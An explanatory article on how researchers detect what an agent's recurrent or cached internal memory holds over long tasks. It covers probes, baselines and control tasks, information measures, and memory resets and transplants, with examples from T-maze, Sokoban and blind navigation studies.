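# How to Detect What an AI Agent's Internal Memory Carries over Long Tasks

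## What is an agent's internal memory, and what counts as carrying information?

An AI agent is a program that works in steps, at each of which it receives an observation (a camera image, a sensor reading, the output of a command) and chooses an action. Many agents learn how to choose through reinforcement learning, in which the program adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Others run on a language model and write their actions as text. Both kinds often need information from earlier in the task, and they keep much of it as numbers. The numbers that an agent carries from one step to the next, and that influence what it does later, are its persistent internal memory. They are stored as long lists of decimals with no labels, so researchers have had to develop indirect ways to find out what the memory holds.

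### A cue and a door

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with two doors at the far end. At step 1, a light shows red or blue. Red means the left door leads to a reward, and blue means the right door does. The agent reaches the doors at step 500, and nothing it observes after step 1 repeats the colour.

Researchers call such an environment partially observable, because the current observation leaves out facts that matter for the current choice. An agent without memory responds to the doors the same way whatever the light showed, so it can only guess. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues built a version of this task called the Passive T-Maze (*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, 2023). The best possible agent without memory scores an average of 0.5 out of 1.0 on it. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a network without memory on short corridors of fixed length, and it chose correctly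 in 50% of episodes (*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A recurrent network, which has memory, reached 100% with the same training method.

Most agent memories fit one general formula:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

Here h_t is the memory after step t, o_t is the observation at that step, and f is a function that the agent learns in training and applies at every step. The agent uses h_t to choose its action. Many agents also feed their own previous action into f. By step 500, whatever remains of the colour has passed through f another 499 times. The lag is the number of steps between the event and the moment of reading, here 499.

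An agent could store the colour in the world instead of in its internal memory, for instance by staying close to the left wall after a red light. The T-Maze corridor prevents this because it is one cell wide.

### Where the memory sits

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. Ni and colleagues used 128. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), control this list with gates: values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies onto its contents. An LSTM has three. The forget gate scales down old content, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the store the rest of the network receives. A GRU makes do with two. Its update gate z mixes old and new,

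new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate,

while its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into computing the candidate.

In the corridor, the exact value of z matters a great deal. If the number that stores the colour has z = 0.01 at every step, and the candidates add nothing about the colour, then 0.99 multiplied by itself 499 times leaves about 0.7% of the original signal at the doors. With z = 0.001, about 61% remains. It is difficult for the network to learn to hold the gate almost shut for the whole walk when the reward arrives at the end. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, LSTM agents began to do worse than guessing at a lag of about 250 steps, while agents built on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, still solved the task at 1,500. A likely reason, given in *Memo* (2025), a study of memory in embodied agents, is that a recurrent summary needs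 much more training because the learning signal must travel back through every update of the memory.

But forgetting can also help an agent. Shchendrigin and colleagues also chained corridors so that each new cue cancelled the last. With ten corridors of random length up to five steps, the LSTM agent succeeded every time, while every other design they tested in that comparison scored zero. They credit the LSTM's learned forget gate.

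A newer family of recurrent models stores a matrix (a grid of numbers) instead of the list that older networks store. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version. At each step the model computes a key, which works as an address, and a value, the content to store, and adds their product to the matrix. A later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. Refined versions add gates that fade the whole matrix, erase an old entry or limit what enters. State space models such as Mamba also compress the past into a state of fixed size, using an update that is linear in the old state.

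A transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer, and compares each new query with all the stored keys. This store is called the KV cache. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that it was originally meant to save time, because without it the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text at each step. In the formula above, f appends new entries to the old memory, so the memory grows with the text. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) compares language models of roughly 380 million parameters. The matrix state of its basic linear-attention models took 6.3 megabytes however long the text ran, while the transformer's cache took 12.6 megabytes for every 1,000 tokens, so the cache becomes larger than the fixed state after about 500 tokens.

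Engineers therefore often compress the cache or evict part of it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that this can silently discard content that a later step needs. The survey classes the cache as working memory unless the system saves it and loads it again in a later session, in which case it counts as long-term memory.

Some agents compress the past into a few learned memory vectors, sometimes called gist tokens. Others write notes in plain text and reread them. According to *FlashMem* (2026), text is transparent but holds little information for the space it takes up. Text notes fall outside internal memory as defined above, but their content enters the KV cache when the model rereads them.

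| Store | What the agent keeps | Size as the task grows | Readable by a person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state (LSTM, GRU) | One list of numbers per layer | Fixed | No |
| Matrix state (linear attention, state space models) | Grids of numbers in each layer | Fixed | No |
| KV cache | A key and a value for every earlier token | Grows, unless compressed | No, though the original text is often on record |
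| Learned memory vectors | A few vectors that summarise the past | Usually fixed | No |
| Text notes | Words | Grows as the agent writes | Yes |

### Present, decodable, used

An activation is a number that a network computes at one layer and one step. A recurrent network's hidden state consists of activations that the network passes to the next step. The network discards most other activations after the step.

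Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term to 2017 work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. In the corridor example, a researcher might run a trained agent through 2,000 episodes, saving its hidden state at step 499 and noting the colour of the light each time. The researcher then fits the probe on half of the episodes and tests it on the other half, leaving the agent's weights unchanged. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the saved numbers and outputs "red" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The simplest baseline is blind guessing, which would score 50%, and the next section covers stricter ones.

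A probe score of 95% is not enough to show that the agent remembers the colour, because that statement combines three claims which need different evidence.

**The information is present.** The standard measure is mutual information, which for a memory h and a colour c is

I(h; c) = Σ p(h, c) log₂ [ p(h, c) / (p(h) p(c)) ],

with the sum running over all combinations of the two (an integral replaces it when h varies continuously). If red and blue are equally likely, the result lies between 0 and 1 bit. It is 0 when the memory has the same distribution after a red light as after a blue one, and 1 when the memory settles the colour completely. The formula takes no account of how hard the colour would be to extract. A perfectly scrambled copy counts in full.

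**The information is decodable.** This claim always concerns a particular kind of decoder. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they have the same sign after red and opposite signs after blue. Together they carry the full bit, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four sign patterns right, while a decoder that multiplies the two numbers gets all four. Non-linear decoders can also do better on real networks. The survey describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages.

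**The agent uses the information.** If one number in the hidden state records the colour, but the weights that lead from it to the choice of door are all zero, the probe scores 100% and the agent still guesses. To find out whether an agent uses information, researchers intervene by changing the memory and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they could overwrite the pattern stored after a red light with the one that normally follows a blue light, and see whether the agent now goes right.

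Shchendrigin and colleagues found something close to the idle-memory case. One of their agents used a transformer whose context was longer than the whole episode, so the step with the cue stayed in its context. On single corridors, the agent still chose correctly only 43% to 57% of the time. The researchers suspect that training became unstable because rewards were so rare.

The clearest demonstration comes from outside the study of agents. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count shapes, then copied activations from one image's run into another's (activation patching). In the final layers, probes read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing the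 same patches' activations changed the answer. A September 2026 study, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found the same mismatch as in the final layers in a model that loops over its own layers: removing the directions found by probes did about as much damage as removing random ones.

Information that an agent uses must be present. If an agent reliably picks the right door, for example, its success rate proves that it carried the colour somehow, even without a probe. But a given probe may fail to find information the agent uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence of absence. A successful probe doesn't prove use either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists learned this earlier. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts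 predict how people categorise it.

### What an ideal memory would hold

To judge a memory, it helps to know what it ought to contain. The theory of partially observable problems has a precise answer, the belief state: the probability of each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and new observation o′, an ideal agent updates its belief b by

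b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

T gives the probability that the action turns state s into state s′, and O gives the probability of seeing o′ in that new state. The agent works out which states its action probably led to, then gives more weight to those that best explain what it now sees.

With a reliable light, the agent becomes certain at step 1 and stays certain. Suppose the light shows the true colour only 80% of the time, and a second, equally unreliable light follows at step 250. One red light gives odds of 4 to 1 for the left door, and a second red raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. One red and one blue, in either order, leave the odds even, so an ideal memory can drop the order of the lights. An agent that acts on the belief does as well as one that acts on its complete history, so it can safely forget any part of that history that the belief state leaves out.

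Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how close trained networks come to this standard in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained five types of recurrent network on T-Mazes and other tasks, and estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief during training. A maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 possible states, so the belief can carry at most 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 out of 7.66. No network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward in the shorter maze. Across training runs, reward rose with mutual information, with a correlation of 0.82 in the shorter maze and 0.53 in the longer one.

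These figures are high, but most of the bits describe the agent's position in the corridor. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two possible treasure locations, so position accounts for 5.67 bits and the cue for one. A network that counted its steps perfectly but forgot the cue could still score 5.67. The total shows that the memory tracks the belief as a whole, but the evidence that the cue survived comes from the reward.

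Lambrechts and colleagues also added randomly drifting quantities that did not affect the reward. The memory's information about them fell during training but did not disappear. With four of these quantities, the memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant facts.

Later work suggests that one-way measures overstate how closely networks' hidden states match beliefs. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested translation in both directions, from hidden state to belief and back. One of their tasks is similar to the cue-and-door task but harder. One door hides a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a treasure (a reward of 10), and the agent can listen for a noisy hint at a penalty of 1. In a simpler gambling task, even the hidden states of untrained recurrent layers translated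 well into beliefs, because they keep a jumbled record of the history from which a strong enough decoder can work out the belief. Translation from belief to hidden state stayed poor after training, even in agents whose rewards were close to optimal. These agents probably keep separate some histories that an ideal memory would merge, such as red-then-blue and blue-then-red.

Kuo and colleagues got closer to the ideal by also training some agents to predict their next observation and reward. The compact layer that fed those agents' decisions matched the belief best in both directions. The prediction training also seemed to help when conditions changed. On a version of the tiger task with more reliable hints than in training, the agents trained to predict averaged −15.9, while the standard agents averaged −25.6.

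Language models show something similar in a narrow setting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 random processes, each with its own hidden states. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered the ideal belief about the hidden state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the activations, the models' predictions generally moved to match it, but writing in an unrelated belief did not have that effect. This is evidence that the models use the belief, as well as that it can be decoded. The evidence covers only next-letter prediction, and Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the stored belief affects anything further ahead.

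An agent may also not need the full belief state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a memory only needs to hold the part of the belief that determines the best action. In the corridor, the agent could remember "go left" and discard "red". Their experiments only partly support this. Under ordinary reward training, most hidden states showed no such structure beyond what a linear readout of the environment's state already supplied. An extra training objective was needed to produce that structure in nearly all of them. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat every gap between a hidden state and the full belief as a defect.

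### Plans and goals

Anyone who wants to read an agent's intentions from its memory needs to distinguish "red" from "go left". A goal is the outcome an agent's actions are directed at, whether someone gave it to the agent or the agent formed it. A plan is a representation of actions the agent has not yet taken. Getting the reward behind the left door is a goal, and walking to the end and turning left is a plan for reaching it. If a wall blocks the way, the plan has to change, but the goal can stay the same.

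Color-Cubes, another task from Shchendrigin and colleagues, separates the two. The agent learns at the start of each round which colour of cube to fetch and normally does not see that colour again, so it has to remember it. The other cubes may jump to new places, so the agent's map of the room can go out of date while the target colour stays the same. All five designs in their main comparison failed completely at the versions with several cubes.

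In the original corridor, a probe cannot tell a past observation, a goal and a plan apart, because red always goes with the left door and the left turn. A probe that predicts "left" from the memory at step 250 could be picking up any of the three. A small change to the experiment helps. One door is now red and the other blue, the agent is told to take the door that matches the light, and the doors' positions are shuffled at random so that the agent sees the arrangement only at step 500. At step 250 the memory can then hold the colour, and with it the goal, but not the correct final turn, because nothing has yet determined which way that will be.

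## How is a memory's content read out, and what must the reading be compared with?

A probe applied at step 250 gives a reading of one moment. To find out how long a memory keeps a fact, researchers repeat the reading at many lags:

1. Run the trained agent through many episodes without changing its weights. Save its memory at every step, along with its observations, its actions and the true state of the environment.
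2. Choose a fact and a lag k, and label each saved memory h_t with the value the fact had k steps earlier. For the present, k is zero. For a plan, use the value k steps later, which is only known once the episode has run on.
3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the memories in some of the episodes.
4. Score the probe on the remaining episodes.
5. Repeat with a new probe for every lag, because the memory may store a fact differently as the fact ages.
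6. Plot the score against the lag, with the baseline scores on the same axes.

With a KV cache, the researcher also has to choose which tokens' entries to read.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a version of this method to facts about the future. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. One of their labels gives, for every square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. The smallest probes use only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stores for a square, with a separate set of 32 weights for each of the five possible answers, or 160 weights in total. As a baseline, they trained other probes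 on the raw observation of the board.

The right score depends on the labels. Many squares are labelled "never", and if 90% of them were, a probe that always answered "never" would be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the five possible answers. The constant probe would score about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, an average of 0.19. For quantities such as distances, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe recovers.

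The choice of episodes also matters, because a probe trained on an agent's own play covers only the situations that play leads to. Lambrechts and colleagues checked their belief measurements for this problem by making their agents take some or all actions at random. The amount of information about the belief in the hidden states still rose during training.

### A memory that leaks

The simplest recurrent memory is a single number that fades a little at each step and adds the newest input:

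h_t = λh_{t-1} + x_t

Suppose the inputs are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Applying the rule again and again gives

h_t = x_t + λx_{t-1} + λ²x_{t-2} + …

so the input from k steps ago has weight λ^k. The variance of the memory is the sum of the squared weights, 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ²). The best linear probe for x_{t-k} recovers a share of its variance equal to the squared correlation between the input and the memory:

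R²(k) = (λ^k)² / [1/(1 − λ²)] = λ^(2k)(1 − λ²)

With λ = 0.99, the input at lag 0 supplies about 0.020 of the memory's variance and the input at lag 100 supplies 0.0027, so even the newest input is barely readable. With λ = 0.9, the newest input is much clearer, with a share of 0.19, but the share at lag 100 is about one ten-billionth. The shares over all lags add up to (1 − λ²)(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …), which is exactly 1 whatever the value of λ, so slower fading spreads the same total over more steps.

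This is the one-number case of a bound that Herbert Jaeger published in 2002. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, define a network's memory capacity as the share of each past input's variance that a linear readout can recover, summed over all lags. If the inputs are independent and the state has N numbers, the capacity lies between 1 and N. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, show why a linear network without noise reaches N. If p_k is the pattern that an input from k steps ago leaves in the state, the state's covariance matrix is C = Σ p_k p_kᵀ, and the recoverable share at lag k is p_kᵀC⁻¹p_k. The shares sum to the trace of C⁻¹C, the N-by-N identity matrix, so the capacity is N, though noise would lower it.

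Networks with the same capacity can forget in very different ways. A delay line of 128 numbers, which shifts its contents by one place at each step, recovers the last 128 inputs perfectly and nothing older. The bound is also a poor guide to how long a single cue can last, because it assumes a stream in which every input is new and counts equally. In the corridor the colour arrives once, and a gated network can reserve one number for it and hold that number for 499 steps.

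Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, showed that total memory capacity is a poor way to compare nonlinear networks. Large inputs push the units to their limits, so the state reflects only the latest input and the capacity drops to 1, but the same network has a capacity of N, the number of units, when small inputs keep it in its nearly linear range. They conclude that the measure has no practical value. A curve of capacity at each lag, measured on the task's own inputs, avoids much of this problem because the task fixes the scale of the inputs.

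At long lags, the usual estimate is also too high. Ballarin and colleagues (2024) calculate that for a memory of N numbers simulated for T steps, the excess at a long lag k is about N/(T − k). For the one-number memory with λ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the estimate at lag 500 would be around 0.002, while the true value is below one millionth. With 100 numbers and 10,000 steps, the excess is only about 0.01 per lag, but over 500 lags it adds roughly 5 to a total that cannot exceed 100. Scoring the probe on held-out episodes removes this bias.

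### Slow facts need no memory

An agent's observations are rarely independent of each other. A robot that moves one cell per step is never more than 50 cells from where it was 50 steps ago, so its present position contains a lot of information about its past one. The same is true of a fuel level, the room the agent is in, or anything else that changes slowly.

Suppose the correlation between observations k steps apart is 0.99^k. An agent with no memory still has the current observation, which alone explains 0.99^(2k) of the variance in the observation k steps back, or about 37% when k is 50.

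| Lag | Leaky memory (λ = 0.99), independent inputs | Copy of the current observation, correlation 0.99 per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.0073 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The copy scores fifty times as high as the genuine memory at every lag, although it stores nothing. An R² of 0.37 at lag 50 is therefore not evidence of memory in such an environment. The current observation also predicts the one 50 steps ahead just as well, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a plan.

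Slow change causes a second problem, well known in neuroscience. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly often appear correlated, because a thousand consecutive steps contain far fewer than a thousand independent samples. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a subject learning which of two actions pays better, and paired it with 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. A standard test classified 42% of these unrelated neurons as encoding the value of one of the actions, although just under 10% were expected by chance. The same test also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode a value. When they applied a corrected test to brain recordings in which others had reported such neurons, they could not detect any.

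The remedy is to compare the result with data that change just as slowly but are unrelated. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* does this with "pseudo-sessions", artificial sessions generated by the same process as the real ones. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* measures false alarms on simulated neurons whose activity is as strongly correlated over time as real neurons' activity. This is easier with an artificial agent, because the researcher can pair the memories from one episode with the labels from another, step for step. Any score the probe then reaches comes from slow change or from the step number.

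### Controls

The most direct way to avoid the slow-variable trap is to measure how much the memory adds to a probe trained on the current observation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) does this by training one probe on the baseline, here the current observation, and another on the baseline and the representation together. Probing the memory alone and subtracting the baseline's score can mislead. In the slow observation above, at lag 10, the current value accounts for 82% of the variance. If the memory stores only the remaining 18%, a probe on the memory alone scores 0.18, and the subtraction gives −0.64, even though the memory holds useful information. Conditional probing gives scores of 0.82 and 1.00, so the memory adds 0.18. When the method was applied to the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that the input words don't already reveal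 turned out to persist in later layers, where it had seemed to decay.

For agents, the baseline should include the previous action and the step number as well as the observation, since a network can keep count of its steps and remember nothing else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. It trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To check for this, the study trains a second set of probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 original probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5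 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Another baseline is an untrained network. The researcher gives a copy of the network fresh random weights, feeds it the observations and actions recorded from the trained agent, and probes its hidden state in the same way. The copy has to follow the trained agent's path, as it does in studies of blind navigating agents, because a random network choosing its own actions would go elsewhere and have a different past. This baseline can be strong. For example, almost every linear network with random weights already has the full memory capacity N. If the trained agent's score only matches the untrained network's, it reflects the architecture and doesn't show what training taught the agent to keep.

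A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the same 45, so a probe could predict the tag only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

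These results are the main reason to limit a probe's size. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%. Less training data and a penalty on large weights could also help. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It did not help consistently.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but their results can be ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on the control task's random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that the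 random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the representation contains. The equivalent for an agent would be a fixed random label for each cell of a maze. A high score on those labels may show that the probe memorises well, or only that the memory records the agent's position very clearly.

All of these comparisons require splitting the data by episode. In the corridor, 2,000 episodes of 500 steps give a million saved memories but only 2,000 independent colours. If a researcher randomly assigns single steps to training and testing, almost every test memory has near-identical neighbours in the training set, and a large probe can identify the episode and output the colour it had in training. With 1,000 whole episodes held out, guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. A plot over 100 lags would still show two or three points above that range by chance, so a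 single peak is weak evidence that the memory carries the colour at that lag.

### How clever may the probe be?

The control-task results favour simple probes, but a simple probe can miss almost all the information a memory holds about an input. Suppose each input to the leaky memory is +1 or −1 at random, and λ is 0.4. At lag 5, a linear probe recovers 0.4¹⁰ × 0.84 of the variance, less than a hundredth of one percent, even though the memory determines that input exactly. All the older inputs together contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 0.67, so the sign of h_t is the sign of the newest input. Subtracting that input from h_t and dividing by 0.4 gives h_{t-1}, whose sign gives the input before. Five rounds of this recover the input at lag 5 with certainty. The procedure works until rounding errors take over, after about 40 steps in standard double precision.

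Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe, however complex. They regard probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a label T. Every probe q gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H_q(T | R) is the average loss of the probe's predictions (their cross-entropy). A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether a probe reads a fact or learns to work it out.

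The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Pimentel and colleagues also point out an awkward consequence. A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the input did. Under a mild assumption, they show that the representations of BERT, another language model, contain exactly as much of this information as the original sentence. Judged only by information content, an agent's raw history would always be at least as good a memory as its hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see a need to define ease of extraction.

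Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They fix a family V of permitted decoders and measure how much the best of them gains from seeing the representation:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the true value y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum for decoders that see nothing. The result, V-information, equals mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, V-information equals R² times the variance of Y. The leaky-memory curve therefore shows V-information for a linear decoder. Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow through computation. For example, decrypting an intercepted message adds no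 Shannon information but makes the message usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of information but little that is usable.

With V-information, the dispute becomes a choice of V, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the fact. For an agent, a natural choice is the set of functions its own later layers could compute. If a single linear layer turns the hidden state into an action, that layer can make little use of a fact that only a deep probe can find, although later memory updates might still convert it into a form the layer can use. Researchers sometimes want far stronger decoders for other purposes, such as reconstructing the text a Mamba model has read or describing an activation in plain language, and these decoders need correspondingly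 strict baselines.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort the probe needs instead of restricting it. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the saved activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the activations are clearly organised by label, the probe becomes accurate early and the whole message is short.

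On ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random tags. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits against 302). Voita and Titov also report that code length stays stable when the probe's size changes, whereas conclusions based on accuracy do not.

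For agent memories, it seems best to plot the results of a linear probe and a small nonlinear one together, because a drop in the linear probe's curve is ambiguous. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents to fly simulated drones and let an outside controller take over temporarily. Afterwards, facts about the task were harder to decode from the hidden state. The memory may have lost those facts or stored them in a form that the probe could not read. If a nonlinear probe can still decode the facts, the memory has not lost them.

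### Erasing, swapping and editing

Even a well-controlled probe only establishes that a fact is decodable. Researchers have three ways of testing whether the agent also uses it.

In a state reset, researchers erase all or part of the memory in the middle of an episode. If an agent that normally finds the right door does so only 50% of the time after a reset at step 250, its choice depended on something in the memory that it could not pick up again later. Researchers can also restart the network and replay only the last m observations before the doors. The smallest m that restores full performance is how far back the agent's memory needs to reach. A memory set to all zeros may be unlike any state the agent met in training, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Inserting the memory from a typical first step is safer. In a transformer, deleting the cache entries of one early token may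 not remove its content, because the model has already used those entries to compute later ones.

A memory transplant copies the memory from one episode into another at the same step. If the memory from a red episode makes an agent in a blue episode turn left, the memory carried whatever decides the turn. A transplant tests a more specific prediction than a reset, which tests only whether the agent fails, and it gives the agent a memory state that really occurs. But it copies everything in the memory, including the agent's record of its position, so the two episodes should differ only in colour. As a control, a transplant between two red episodes should change nothing.

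An intervention on a single fact edits only the part of the memory that a probe reads. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give a formula for the smallest such edit. If a linear probe has weights p and its output p · h is below a target α, the new memory is

h′ = h + (α − p · h) p / ‖p‖²

For example, with h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 8, the probe's output is 3 before the edit. The formula moves the memory to (1.6, 0.8), where the output is 8. If the probe reads something the agent uses, the agent's behaviour should change in the direction the new output predicts, and an equally large edit in a random direction should not have the same effect. Over a long task, it also matters whether the edit lasts. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of a recurrent network that predicts how its environment will change, describes a way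 to measure this. The method removes one direction from the hidden state, lets the network keep running, and compares the probe's output k steps later with the output from an unedited run. If the network receives the same observations in both runs, the memory must have carried any difference between the outputs.

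## What do navigating and foraging agents remember of their past?

An agent in the corridor has to keep one fact for a long time, but an agent that crosses a house or looks for food in open country has to remember many places without knowing in advance which will matter. In the most thorough study of this kind of memory, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could not see to walk to a given point in computer models of real houses. An agent could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it had 2,000 steps in which to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. At every step it received the goal's coordinates, its own position and its heading, all measured from its starting point, but no information about walls or furniture.

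Each agent's memory was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit passes two numbers to the next step, for a total of 3,072. The agents were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and their training included no maps. They reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes, all set in houses that were new to them.

The blind agents were less impressive on path efficiency, which the study measured by dividing the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the route taken, counting a failed episode as zero. They averaged 62.9%, while an agent with a depth camera from earlier work averaged 83.0%. But they did much better than a simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way to its other side. That rule's efficiency was only 46%, even when an oracle supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

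The blind agents found obstacles by bumping into them, and they spent most of each episode near a wall. They had no collision sensor, but an agent could infer a collision if it tried to step forward and its position hardly changed. This requires remembering the previous step, because the current reading gives only the new position. A linear probe on the memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, against 50% for random guessing. When Wijmans and colleagues made the probe use as few of the memory's 3,072 numbers as possible, it reached 96% accuracy with ten.

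Another of their experiments separates this kind of memory from what an agent learns in training. They trained some agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. These agents learned near-perfect routes and did not follow walls, but they failed every time in a new house. Their knowledge of the layout was in the network's weights, whereas the main agents had to learn the layout afresh in each episode and so had to store it in the hidden state.

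### How many steps back?

The researchers truncated the memory by restarting the network with its memory set to zeros and letting it process only the last k observations before each action. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded, even though that one observation includes the goal and the agent's position. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agents travel 89 metres on average.

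The figure of 1,000 is a rough estimate, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. As with any reset, some of the damage may come from putting the agent in a situation it never met in training. They therefore trained new agents with a fixed limit on k. These did better than the original agents under the same limit, which suggests that the first test overstated how much history the task requires. Even so, agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the largest feasible, did not match an agent with unlimited memory. That shortfall may be partly a side effect of training, because a larger limit also changed the effective batch size (the amount of data used for each weight update). It seems safe to say only that the agents use information hundreds of steps old.

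### Giving one agent's memory to another

Truncation shows that old observations matter, but not what the agent keeps from them. To study what it keeps, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted memory from one agent to another. After a blind agent had walked from a start S to a target T, they placed a second blind agent at S with the first agent's final memory and the same target. The second agent had the same design but its own weights, trained on memories transplanted in this way. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

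Two controls tested how much of this gain came from the memory. One gave the second agent an empty memory, and the other gave it the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the first agent's path. With the first agent's memory, the second agent scored 13 points higher on path efficiency and 4 points higher on success than with either control. The untrained network's memory was no better than the empty one.

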